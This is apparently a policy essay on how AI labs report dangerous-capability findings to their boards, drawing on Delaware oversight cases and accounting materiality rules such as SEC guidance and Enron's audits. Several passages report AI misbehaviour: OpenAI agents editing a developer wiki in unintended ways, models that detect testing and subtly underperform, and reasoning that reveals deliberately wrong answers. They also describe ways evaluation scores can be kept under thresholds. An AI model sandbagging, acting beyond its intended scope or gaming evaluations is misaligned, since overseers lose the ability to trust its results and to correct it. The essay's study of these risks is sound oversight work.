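The policies of three other companies are less specific about directors. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, an internal governance body reviews the company's response and must accept the safety argument before general release. Google DeepMind also aims to share information with governments if a model at one of these levels poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public. The framework has no rule for telling the board of Alphabet, its parent company.

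Neither Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) nor xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) commits the company to telling its directors about a dangerous-capability finding. Meta's framework leaves the judgement of risk to senior decision-makers, who consider evidence from internal and external experts. Under xAI's framework, each major risk has an assigned owner, and the company would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm.

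| Company and event | Who decides | What the board hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: regular Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision, report and staff feedback, promptly after approval; the Trust gets the same |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models | The same two executives, with the board and the Trust | Board and Trust must both approve |
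| Anthropic: alleged breach of the policy | The company investigates | Quarterly update, whether or not it substantiates the allegation |
| Anthropic: substantiated breach with "a material safety risk" | The company | Prompt notice |
| Anthropic: internal model with much greater sabotage or research risks | The company | No separate notice; public analysis within 30 days of the determination |
| OpenAI: decision on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive or designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Safety and Security Committee can see the process and ask for reports; no deadline |
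| OpenAI: fast-moving risk of severe harm | Company leadership, with the chair of the Safety Advisory Group | No set notice |
| OpenAI: AI safety incident | Response teams | No published rule |
| OpenAI: employee's safety concern | Compliance team, with experts | Safety and Security Committee hears "as appropriate" |
| Google DeepMind: model nears or reaches a critical capability level | Internal governance body | No set notice |
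| Meta: assessment of a model's risk | Senior decision-makers | No set notice |
| xAI: imminent threat of serious harm | The company | No set notice; law enforcement hears immediately |

In nearly every row, the board hears after the decision or has no fixed right to hear at all. The exception is Anthropic's rule on rivals' models, and even there the executives see the report first. There is a reasonable case for this order. The board's role is to supervise the executives, and if it had to approve every safety decision, it would soon be doing their job. Directors can also judge a decision better when the reasons for it are written down. But the case is weakest for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. Even if the board hears promptly after such a release and replaces the chief executive, it can't recall the copies.

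Few of the entries set a deadline in days or months. Anthropic's uses a quarterly update and the word "promptly", and its 30-day limit applies to publication. Vague deadlines can have an advantage, since a company given 30 days to tell its board might take all 30, while "promptly" probably means much sooner in a real emergency. But they make it hard to show afterwards that anyone was late.

Boards may hear much more than the policies require. A chief executive who wants the directors' support has good reason to tell them about a bad result before they read about it, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings after the break-in. The table shows what each company has committed to do even if its chief executive would prefer not to.

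### A serious finding that crosses no threshold

Under OpenAI's procedure, if a model's automated test results stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further. The recommendation goes to the company's leadership, and the matter can end there. This is usually right, because most results below a threshold are unremarkable, but it is wrong when a result is important for another reason, for example because the model has improved three times faster than anyone forecast.

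Some dangerous abilities fall outside the thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 governance framework partly restores it as "harmful manipulation", which includes interference in elections. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is a better remedy than testing before it. If a tester discovered that a new model could change most people's votes in ten minutes, she would have no High or Critical level to compare the result with. She could raise a concern with the compliance team, but that team and the executives would decide whether it was appropriate to tell the directors.

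Thresholds handle a model's behaviour less well than its abilities, because they describe what a model could do, while incidents often show what a model did with abilities that were already known. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts came from OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

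The wiki incident matters because agents were using someone else's website in a way OpenAI had not intended. Writing on a wiki is not an advanced skill, and no capability threshold would forbid a model to have it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. If so, the finding reached the company's leaders but went no further, and they had no clear rule for what to do with it.

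OpenAI published such a rule for the public on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend, and came with six reports of cases from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This began with an embarrassing discovery by outsiders. The incident had not triggered any of the thresholds, which had been in place for well over a year.

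Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report can include an incident that crosses no threshold, because the report must cover models' behaviour as well as their capabilities, along with any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". But Anthropic would have to decide that the incident was important enough, and the board might have to wait months for the report. The quicker routes to the board are for breaches of the policy, and a model's misbehaviour does not necessarily reveal a breach by any employee.

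### What company law expects directors to hear

Company law starts from directors' duties rather than a list of dangerous capabilities. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges have developed a duty of oversight for directors over the past thirty years. A shareholder who thinks directors have breached this duty can sue them on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

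The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Prosecutors accused Caremark of paying doctors to send it patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, thought their claim was very weak and approved a small settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them important information in time, which means they cannot defend themselves simply by saying that nobody told them.

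In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty either by utterly failing to set up any reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Both require bad faith, so a director who tried to build a decent system but built a poor one is not liable.

For years shareholders almost always lost these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed what a winning complaint might look like. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2015. Three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings in the years before, including positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them.

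Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and that inspectors regularly visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that these were arrangements for managers, and that the question was what the board had done. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It let the case proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

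In the 2021 Boeing case, the court applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two of the company's 737 MAX planes had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that before the first crash, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for the safety of its planes and did not regularly discuss safety. They also alleged that managers reported on safety when they chose to, and that employees had no reliable way to get complaints to the directors. After the first crash, according to the shareholders, the board accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem.

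Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to proceed on both grounds. The board had allegedly failed to set up a system for overseeing safety and then ignored the first crash, a clear warning that something might be wrong with the plane. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Blue Bell's managers had the test results, but no rule required them to send those results to the directors. By that standard, the published policies at OpenAI and Anthropic have different weaknesses. OpenAI has a board safety committee, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked, but it has not published a firm requirement that managers report findings to that committee. Anthropic's policy firmly requires Risk Reports to be sent on a regular schedule, but does not assign safety to a particular committee of directors. Both companies are well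 ahead of Blue Bell, and each could fix its weakness with very little effort by copying the other.

In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. An officer who sees a serious warning sign has to deal with it or report it upwards. On that reasoning, a head of safety who learned that test scores were unreliable could not justify keeping quiet by saying that company policy did not require her to report it. But most of the people who first see a finding are not officers, so this duty does not apply to them.

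### How far the duty binds AI companies

The duty is weaker than it seems from these cases. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing directors lost a trial. The judges let both cases continue on the assumption that the shareholders' allegations were true, and never had to decide whether the allegations were true. A shareholder of OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to get even that far, because both companies plainly have reporting systems, and gaps in a system are not evidence of bad faith.

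A shareholder suing directors also has a much stronger case if the company has broken a law. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after Russian hackers used one of its products to get into the networks of many of its customers. The full board had gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The judge thought the board's oversight was poor, but the company had not violated any law on cybersecurity and he saw no bad faith. Directors have wide freedom to take business risks, and courts are reluctant to punish them for risks that turn out badly.

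Until recently, almost any decision about a dangerous-capability finding would have counted as a business risk in this sense. California's frontier AI law has changed that to some extent by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI addresses the law's requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework rather than its better-known Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic does so in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If OpenAI's directors let managers ignore the incident procedure in the Frontier Governance Framework, a shareholder could allege that they had tolerated a violation of the law. That would be much harder to argue if managers ignored a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

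The duty's reach also depends on each company's structure. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's operating company has the same form, but when it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. However, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The foundation has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the attorney general is the main person who could hold the committee to account. The two boards shared most of their members when OpenAI restructured, which makes this accountability gap smaller in practice.

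Alphabet and Meta also began as Delaware corporations, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so it is harder to call the safety of AI models "mission critical" for them than it was to call food safety that for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. A court might well accept that AI safety is mission critical now that both companies spend well over $100 billion a year, largely on data centres, though no Delaware court has yet had to decide the question. xAI started in Nevada, and SpaceX, which took it over in 2026, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Nevada and Texas both give directors more protection than Delaware does.

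Even where the duty of oversight applies in full, directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. A person who fell ill because a model had helped someone make a weapon could not sue the directors for breaching it, although she might have other claims against the company. Only shareholders could sue, and they would have to show that the company had suffered a loss. If the board never heard about a dangerous finding, and the company released the model and no harm happened to follow, shareholders would have profited from the launch and have no loss to sue over.

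## Numerical cut-offs and how they fail

Company policies and company law both leave someone to judge how important a finding is. A numerical cut-off seems to remove most of that judgement, because people presume that it separates the items that matter from those that don't. Auditors have used numerical cut-offs for decades, and AI companies now set similar ones for test scores.

### Five per cent of what?

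An auditor who finds an error in a company's accounts divides it by a larger figure from the same accounts, called the benchmark. This is often the year's profit, but it can also be revenue, total assets, shareholders' equity or a single line of the accounts. By a common rule of thumb, an error of less than five per cent of the benchmark is immaterial unless it results from something outrageous, such as senior managers taking the company's money for themselves.

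Auditors had good reasons to want such a rule. They can't check every transaction in a large company, so they test a sample, and they need to know beforehand how large an error to look for. At the end they have a list of errors that the client would rather not correct. A percentage gives them a quick answer and should lead them to treat similar clients alike.

In practice it did so only roughly. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) mentions two early studies that the FASB had considered by 1980. One suggested that auditors widely used a cut-off of five to ten per cent of net income, and the other found little uniformity in their judgements. Both could be right, because ten per cent allows an error twice as large as five per cent, and two auditors who agree on the percentage can still apply it to different benchmarks.

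The SEC's staff wrote the bulletin because some companies were abusing the idea of materiality. According to the SEC's press release *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999), these companies made adjustments they called "immaterial" to manage their reported profits. Managers who know the cut-off can deliberately misstate profits by amounts that fall below it.

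In the bulletin, the staff imagined a company whose errors together overstated its net income by four per cent, or two cents a share. Its managers and auditor concluded that the errors were immaterial because no figure was off by more than five per cent. The staff did not object to using five per cent as "an initial step", but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The auditor must also consider the circumstances, and the staff listed factors to look for.

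The FASB had also refused to set a general percentage, reasoning that only people who have all the facts can judge what is material. That is sensible for accuracy, but the people who have all the facts are often the managers whose accounts are in question.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the percentage. Suppose Harrow, a fictional pump maker, earned $40 million, $44 million, $38 million and $42 million in four successive years. In the fifth year a flood closed its main factory and it reported $6 million. Its auditor then found that Harrow had counted $1.2 million of stock it did not have, so its true profit was $4.8 million.

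The error is 20 per cent of this year's profit, which is plainly material, but 3.5 per cent of the average profit over the five years ($34 million), which is below the cut-off.

There is a good case for measuring errors against average profit. If Harrow had earned $1 million this year, an error of $60,000 would have counted as material, and if it had earned nothing, the auditor could not have calculated a percentage. An investor who wants to know what Harrow will be worth in ten years may reasonably care more about a normal year than about the flood. But a bank that expects Harrow to repay $5 million out of this year's profit needs to know that the profit was $4.8 million. The right benchmark depends on what the reader has to decide, and the five per cent rule doesn't specify one.

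One test of an auditor's good faith is whether he would also have used the average in a boom year. If Harrow had earned $80 million, the average would have given a stricter cut-off than that year's profit, and few clients would have suggested using it.

### Enron's 1997 accounts

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In its audit of Enron's 1997 accounts, Arthur Andersen proposed corrections worth $51 million, or 49 per cent of the $105 million net income Enron had reported. Enron declined to make the corrections that year, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway.

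C. E. Andrews, Andersen's global head of auditing, defended this decision to a U.S. Senate committee later that December. He said that because Enron had taken large one-off charges in 1997, the audit team had compared the $51 million with "normalized" earnings, meaning profit without the items that made the year hard to compare with others. The corrections were less than eight per cent of that figure, so the team judged them immaterial.

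Andrews did not give the figure for normalized earnings, but it must have been more than $637 million for $51 million to be less than eight per cent of it. He said Enron had reported profits of $453 million in 1994, $520 million in 1995 and $584 million in 1996, so Andersen was using a benchmark higher than the reported profit in any of those years. The corrections would have been almost ten per cent of the average profit for the three years.

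A figure of about $650 million isn't absurd, since Enron's profits had been growing by 12 to 15 per cent a year. A benchmark of $105 million would have exaggerated the importance of errors in a year when the business had perhaps not changed much. But the corrections were still more than five per cent of the higher figure, and normalized earnings would have had to exceed $1 billion to bring them below that level. To treat the corrections as immaterial, Andersen needed a cut-off nearer ten per cent as well as the favourable benchmark.

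*Rush to judgment* (Morrison, 2004), a defence of Andersen by a former employee, adds that the $51 million was largely a matter of timing. Enron recorded such corrections a year late, so anyone who moves the 1997 corrections back into 1997 should also take out the 1996 corrections that Enron recorded that year. This is a fair point, which Andrews also made, and it would shrink the $51 million, though neither says by how much. But it also depends on one year being much like the next, and in 1997 Enron's reported profit fell by more than four-fifths.

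Enron's collapse had much more to do with the partnerships it had kept out of its accounts than with the waived corrections. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, including two of these entities would have reduced 1997 net income by another $28 million. Together with the $51 million, that would have left $26 million of the original $105 million, before accounting for the 1996 corrections. Enron's restatement removed $586 million, about a fifth of the profit it had reported over nearly four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*.

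A cut-off can also determine what auditors examine. In 2000 Enron recorded $172 million as an asset when it should have subtracted it from shareholders' equity. Andrews told the U.S. Senate committee that this was less than a third of one per cent of total assets, so the transaction was too small to fall within the scope of the audit. In the next quarter Enron treated several more transactions the same way, adding about $828 million to the error. Anyone who had examined the first transaction would have found a mistaken method that the company was about to use again.

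### Score lines in AI tests

OpenAI sets warning levels for its automated tests in advance. A model that scores at one of these levels may have reached a capability threshold. The tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, because testers will not ask a novice to make a real weapon with the model's help.

OpenAI says that low scores on some tests "can help rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, the company also weighs other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment".

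This makes sense if the test is easier than the real task. Suppose that last year Calder chose 50 per cent on its virology questions as a warning line. A model that gets most of the questions wrong probably can't guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Calder's new model scored 61 per cent, so it can answer questions about viruses, but it may be useless to a beginner whose cell culture has died for no obvious reason. Calder should therefore investigate further, though it might reasonably have stopped there if the model had scored 30 per cent.

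A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the best performance the model can give. OpenAI regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. This makes it hard to rule out an ability because of a low score. A model that scores 30 per cent today might score 55 per cent six months later with better tools. Calder would therefore have to set its cut-off well below the level that worries it and repeat the test from time to time, even after releasing the model.

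### A doubled rate of progress

Most capability thresholds are described in words, with numbers used only in the tests. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers in the definition. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress speeds up to twice its usual rate for reasons probably related to automating the research.

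The cost of replacing the researchers is easy to calculate. If a company pays 1,000 researchers an average of $600,000 each, it spends $600 million a year, and models that could do all of their work for up to $3 billion would qualify. Finding out whether models could do all of it is much harder. The company could hand one team's work to the models for a month, but a bad choice of research direction might take a year to show. A model that could do 95 per cent of the work would not meet this part of the definition, although the company's research might already be moving extremely fast.

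A doubled rate of progress covers that case. Anthropic defines it as making two normal years' progress in one. In its example, the computing power used for training normally triples in a year and the algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold gain. Two normal years give 9 × 9, so a company that has doubled its rate makes an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

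Because the gains multiply, a company that progresses at *m* times the normal rate improves by a factor of 9 to the power *m* in a year. The value of *m* is the logarithm of the actual gain divided by the logarithm of the normal gain.

The value of *m* depends heavily on what gain counts as normal. Suppose that Anthropic measured an 81-fold gain. If the normal gain is 9-fold, *m* is exactly 2, which meets the threshold. A normal gain of 10-fold would put *m* below the threshold, at 1.91, and one of 8-fold would put it above, at 2.11. The factor of 1.97 that METR derived from one indicator would, in Anthropic's example, mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, and it is hard to believe that anyone can measure algorithmic efficiency that precisely.

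Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline prevents a false alarm after an unusually slow spell. But once AI contributes significantly, no new period can serve as a baseline, so researchers have to compare the present with an increasingly distant past, when companies used different tests and trained models differently.

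They must also decide what caused the acceleration. If the company has hired more researchers or bought more computers, progress might have sped up anyway. Anthropic asks only that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. That leniency is sensible, because no one can rerun the year without the AI. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output. For example, researchers who design twice as many experiments may simply wait longer for the same computers to run them.

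Very few people could measure all this in time. Outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models or most of the data on its computing power and algorithms. A regulator would need the company's private records and staff who could interpret them. Anthropic has its own records, but it might need a year to be confident that the pace of progress had doubled, and by then it would have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

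Anthropic deals with the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which is how it could declare the threshold met in November. Counting forecasts is probably right for a threshold meant to give warning. But it gives up much of the advantage of a numerical threshold, because two people with the same data can make different forecasts and neither can show that the other is wrong until later.

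Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with lighter requirements. One possibility would be a threshold based on the share of research projects that models complete without human help. This would be a crude measure, but someone could calculate it every month.

### How the failures compare

Managers who know that the cut-off is five per cent can misstate profits by 4.9 per cent. The SEC's staff believed that investors would care about any practice of misstating profits up to just short of a cut-off. They also treated the managers' intention as evidence that a misstatement mattered, since managers are unlikely to adjust a figure they think nobody cares about.

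A company can keep a test score below the cut-off without falsifying anything. Calder could test an earlier version of the model, stop improving its prompts once the score reached 49 per cent, or limit the number of attempts. A model with a one in five chance of breaking into a practice system on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. An honest team might report either 20 or 89 per cent. Calder can guard against this only by settling the version, the tools and the number of attempts before anyone has seen a result.

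A further weakness of AI tests is that a model, unlike the pumps in Harrow's warehouse, may be able to affect the result. OpenAI's examples of the lowest tier of loss-of-control risk include a model that can understand it is being tested, if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to.

Comparing a new model with last year's is the AI counterpart of Andersen's "normalized" earnings. Suppose one novice in ten can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, and each new model raises the success rate by six percentage points. No model looks much more dangerous than the one before, but with the fifth the success rate reaches 40 per cent, four times the rate without AI.

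OpenAI and Anthropic both fix the year of comparison to stop the baseline from creeping upwards. When OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. As time passes, though, it becomes harder to run a fair comparison with tools that hardly anybody still uses, and the result is a weaker measure of how much danger one more release would add.

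Numbers also look more exact than they are. At the House Financial Services Committee hearing *The Enron Collapse* (2001), Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, complained that many people think earnings per share is so precise that it "could not be two pennies higher or two pennies lower", when he saw accounting as much more of an art. Andersen was Enron's auditor, so he had an interest in taking this view, but he had a point. Accountants accept larger errors in figures that are hard to estimate, so an error that would be material in a company's unpaid bills may be trivial in its estimate of what a lawsuit will cost.

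A test score is more like the lawsuit. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 49 and 51 per cent differ by two answers, and the model might answer those questions differently tomorrow. Calder would be foolish to investigate one score but not the other.

The five per cent rule has an advantage over a score line because the size of a material error rises with a company's profit, which usually grows as the company does. A test, by contrast, has a fixed maximum of 100 per cent. Leading models already outdo specialists in virology, so if Calder sets its line at the specialists' average of 45 per cent, every new model will probably cross it. The score will then no longer help to tell a worrying model from an ordinary one. By OpenAI's reasoning, the test will also no longer be able to rule anything out, and Calder will have to rely on slow and expensive studies with people.

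Calder could raise the line to 80 per cent, but if it raises the line whenever a model crosses it, nobody will take the line seriously. It would do better to switch to a harder test, and to choose that test before the old one stops being useful.

The most basic problem is that the easiest things to measure tend to be furthest from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold. The computing power used to train a model is fairly simple to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But a smaller model can still be dangerous, and a cut-off based on computing power may overwhelm evaluators with harmless large models. The Forum considers such a cut-off an initial filter at best, which is close to the SEC staff's view of five per cent. If evaluators look only at models above the cut-off,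 they could miss a dangerous small one, much as Andersen's audit missed the $172 million.

At the other extreme, a company could set a limit on risk itself, such as the probability that a model will contribute to a certain number of deaths. Aviation regulators do this for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but they have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. AI companies have neither advantage. Capability thresholds are a compromise. They are more closely related to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk, though they leave out much of how people will use a model.

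Accountants have less of this problem because an error in the profit figure is measured in money, which is most of what an investor cares about. A virology score is a proxy for what a stranger might manage to do in a laboratory, which depends on the stranger and the laboratory as well as the model.

### What numbers are good for

Critics could challenge Andersen's decision because it rested on figures. They could divide 51 by 105, and they could work out from "less than eight per cent" roughly what the benchmark must have been. If Andersen had said only that its experienced auditors thought the corrections unimportant, critics would have had very little to check.

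A numerical cut-off also makes reporting faster. When Calder's tester sees a score of 61 per cent against a cut-off of 50, she can notify the safety team the same afternoon, without first deciding how worried to be or persuading her manager to worry too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies decide more efficiently when they set thresholds in advance, and that without them decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. At Calder, the tester would have to ask a manager with a launch nine weeks away whether 61 per cent is high.

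When a score exceeds a cut-off, a manager can still argue that it doesn't matter, perhaps because the questions had leaked into the training data. But the score is already on record as too high, so the manager has to make the case for dismissing it, and someone else can check whether that case is right. Without a cut-off, a tester would have to prove that the score mattered.

A crude cut-off is good enough when a high score only has to prompt a note. Scores below the cut-off are more of a worry. If the model had scored 48 per cent, the tester would have had no duty to write to anyone, and her team, with plenty of other tests to run, would have had little reason to look further. The SEC's staff could insist that five per cent was only a first step because an auditor has to sign the accounts and may later have to defend that decision to a regulator or a court. At most AI companies, nobody has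 to sign a statement that a score of 48 per cent was unimportant.

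## Qualitative factors and how they fail

Auditors also have to decide what to do about errors below a cut-off. They look at qualitative factors, which are circumstances other than size that can make an item matter. For example, a correction to the value of a company's inventory may be trivial next to its profit but still put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

### The SEC's nine circumstances

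The SEC's staff listed nine such circumstances in their 1999 bulletin and noted that the list was incomplete. They wrote it for misstatements, where a figure in the accounts differs from the true one. A capability finding is usually not an error in this sense. The nearest equivalent is leaving a finding out of a report, so applying each factor means asking what the reader would wrongly believe without the finding. If nobody tells Calder's board about the virology score of 61 per cent, the directors will probably assume that the new model is about as good at virology as the old one.

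| Circumstance in the SEC's list | Closest counterpart in a capability finding |
|---|---|
| The figure is an exact count rather than an estimate | Weak. Testers can count correct answers exactly, but what the count implies about real harm is always an estimate |
| The error hides a change in profits or another trend | Leaving out the finding hides the fact that models are improving faster than before |
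| The error hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | None. Outside analysts do not publish an agreed forecast of each new model's dangerous abilities |
| The error turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A choice about scoring moves the model across a warning line or capability threshold |
| The error concerns a part of the business that managers have called important | The finding concerns an area that the safety policy singles out, such as biology |
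| The error affects compliance with regulation | The finding determines whether the company owes a government a report |
| The error affects compliance with a loan agreement or other contract | The finding affects a promise to a customer, a partner or an outside evaluator |
| The error raises managers' pay | The finding could delay a launch on which someone's bonus depends |
| The error conceals something unlawful | Leaving out the finding hides a breach of the law or of the company's own safety policy |

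The factor in the first row can also work in a company's favour, because accountants accept larger errors in rough estimates. Nearly every conclusion from a dangerous-capability evaluation is a rough estimate, so an AI company could use this factor to excuse almost anything.

### Trends, thresholds and intent

Suppose a company's profit rose from $40 million to $42 million to $44 million and then fell to $43.5 million, but the company reported $44.5 million because of a $1 million error. The error is only 2.3 per cent of the profit, yet it makes the first fall in years look like another rise.

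A change in trend is probably the most useful factor for capability findings. Suppose three successive Calder models scored 10, 14 and 18 per cent on a cyber test with a warning line at 50, and the next one scores 34. That is still well below the line, but at the old pace Calder was eight models away from it, and at the new pace the next model will reach it. A director who has to approve next year's spending on safeguards would want to know this now.

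A single jump in scores isn't a trend, and it may have happened because the tester gave the new model better tools. She can check by retesting the old model with the same tools. When Calder replaces a test that has become too easy, it should run both tests on at least one model. Otherwise nobody will be able to compare the new scores with the old ones, and Calder could hide a trend by accident.

The second useful factor is whether a misstatement turns a loss into a profit. Suppose the warning line is 50 per cent and the model gets 51 of 100 virology questions right. Someone then drops three questions as ambiguous, all of which the model had answered correctly. Its score is now 48 out of 97, or 49.5 per cent, which is below the line. The model is as dangerous as before, but anyone who reads that it scored below the line would want to know that the result depended on dropping three questions,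 who dropped them and when.

The SEC staff did not include intent in their list, but they counted it as evidence that managers expected investors to care about a figure. They added that intent alone does not make a misstatement material. They also thought investors would want to know about any practice that let managers adjust every profit figure.

Both arguments apply to test scores. If Calder's manager dropped the three questions because the model had got them right, he evidently thought the warning line mattered, and he may have done the same on other tests. If he dropped them because two virologists had complained about the wording before anyone ran the test, he also acted on purpose, but harmlessly. The purpose that matters is misleading the reader, which is hard to prove, though a record of when he made the decision would help a great deal.

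A model's own behaviour can raise the same worry. Two wrong answers in 100 barely affect a score, but if the model's written reasoning shows that it had worked out the right answers first, its other scores may also be too low. This applies whether or not a model can really intend anything.

### How managers used the list

*The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) studies managers' written defences of their judgements that errors were immaterial. A company that finds a material error in its past accounts must restate them and publicly warn investors not to rely on the old version. If the managers consider the error immaterial, they can correct it much more quietly, by adjusting this year's figures or by revising last year's and explaining the change in a footnote. The SEC's staff sometimes write to ask managers for their reasoning. The company has ten days to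 reply, and the letters later become public.

The researchers began with 2,748 quiet corrections that American companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The SEC had asked the companies to explain 116 of them. It kept eight of these exchanges confidential at the companies' request. The researchers read the other 108 and recorded which arguments the managers used.

In most of the 108 cases, the error exceeded five per cent of earnings in at least one quarter or year. In about half, it came to at least 23.7 per cent of some period's earnings. The managers generally disclosed these figures and then explained why they didn't matter. A common explanation was that profits had been unusually low in that period, which is what Andersen said about Enron in 1997. When the researchers compared those profits with the same company's profits in other periods, 17 to 26 per cent of these claims looked suspect.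 The SEC did not challenge any of them. Overall, it challenged about 16 per cent of the explanations, and it explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4 per cent of cases.

Nine in ten explanations discussed at least one of the SEC's nine circumstances, and about half discussed all nine. In roughly 40 per cent, the error was judged immaterial even though at least one of the circumstances was acknowledged to apply.

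The SEC's staff wrote the list to catch small errors that matter, and did not suggest that a large error becomes immaterial if nothing on the list applies to it. But a manager defending an error of 20 per cent would mainly use the list to report that the error hid no trend, broke no loan agreement and raised nobody's pay. The list therefore also helped managers to dismiss large errors as immaterial. Sara Lee, a food company, sent the SEC 13 pages about an error that exceeded five per cent of net income in several periods. The company went through most of the list's nine circumstances and concluded that the error would not have changed a reasonable person's judgement. The SEC had no further questions. Sara Lee may well have been right, but the length and care of its answer do not prove it.

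The factors also worked partly as the staff had intended, since the SEC was more likely to challenge a company that admitted one of them applied. The sample overrepresents larger and more complicated errors because the SEC tended to ask about those. In most of the 2,748 corrections, the error was probably small. Acito and colleagues consider the SEC's restraint defensible, given how subjective these judgements are, but think it could examine claims about unusually low profits more closely.

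An AI company that copied the list could expect the same result. The safety team would receive a score of 61 per cent, against a warning line of 50, with a written explanation that the score fits the trend, breaks no law and affects no contract. All of that might be true even if the model could help someone make a weapon.

### Words of degree in AI policies

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relies more on words of degree than on lists of circumstances. It covers the risk that a model enables biological or chemical attacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". A model in the lowest of its three tiers may give "minor uplift", and one in the middle tier gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had.

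OpenAI adds examples to clarify the difference. In the lowest tier, a model "troubleshoots common failure modes" and gives step-by-step guidance. In the middle tier, it provides information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting" and would be hard for a non-specialist to find. Suppose Calder's model correctly tells a beginner why his cell culture died. One tester could call this a common failure and put the model in the lowest tier, while another could put it in the middle tier because the beginner had searched for a week without finding the answer. The middle tier calls for much stronger safeguards, so the safeguards required would depend on which tester writes the report.

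Vague words can cover things nobody foresaw. Suppose Calder's policy requires a full round of tests for any model that is "significantly more capable" than the last one. That could include a leap in some ability that no test measures yet, which a numerical rule would miss. But the phrase can also support opposite decisions about the same model. If the average score across all subjects rose by only two points but virology rose by 23, an engineer who wants to skip the tests and a tester who wants to run them can both use the phrase correctly to make their case.

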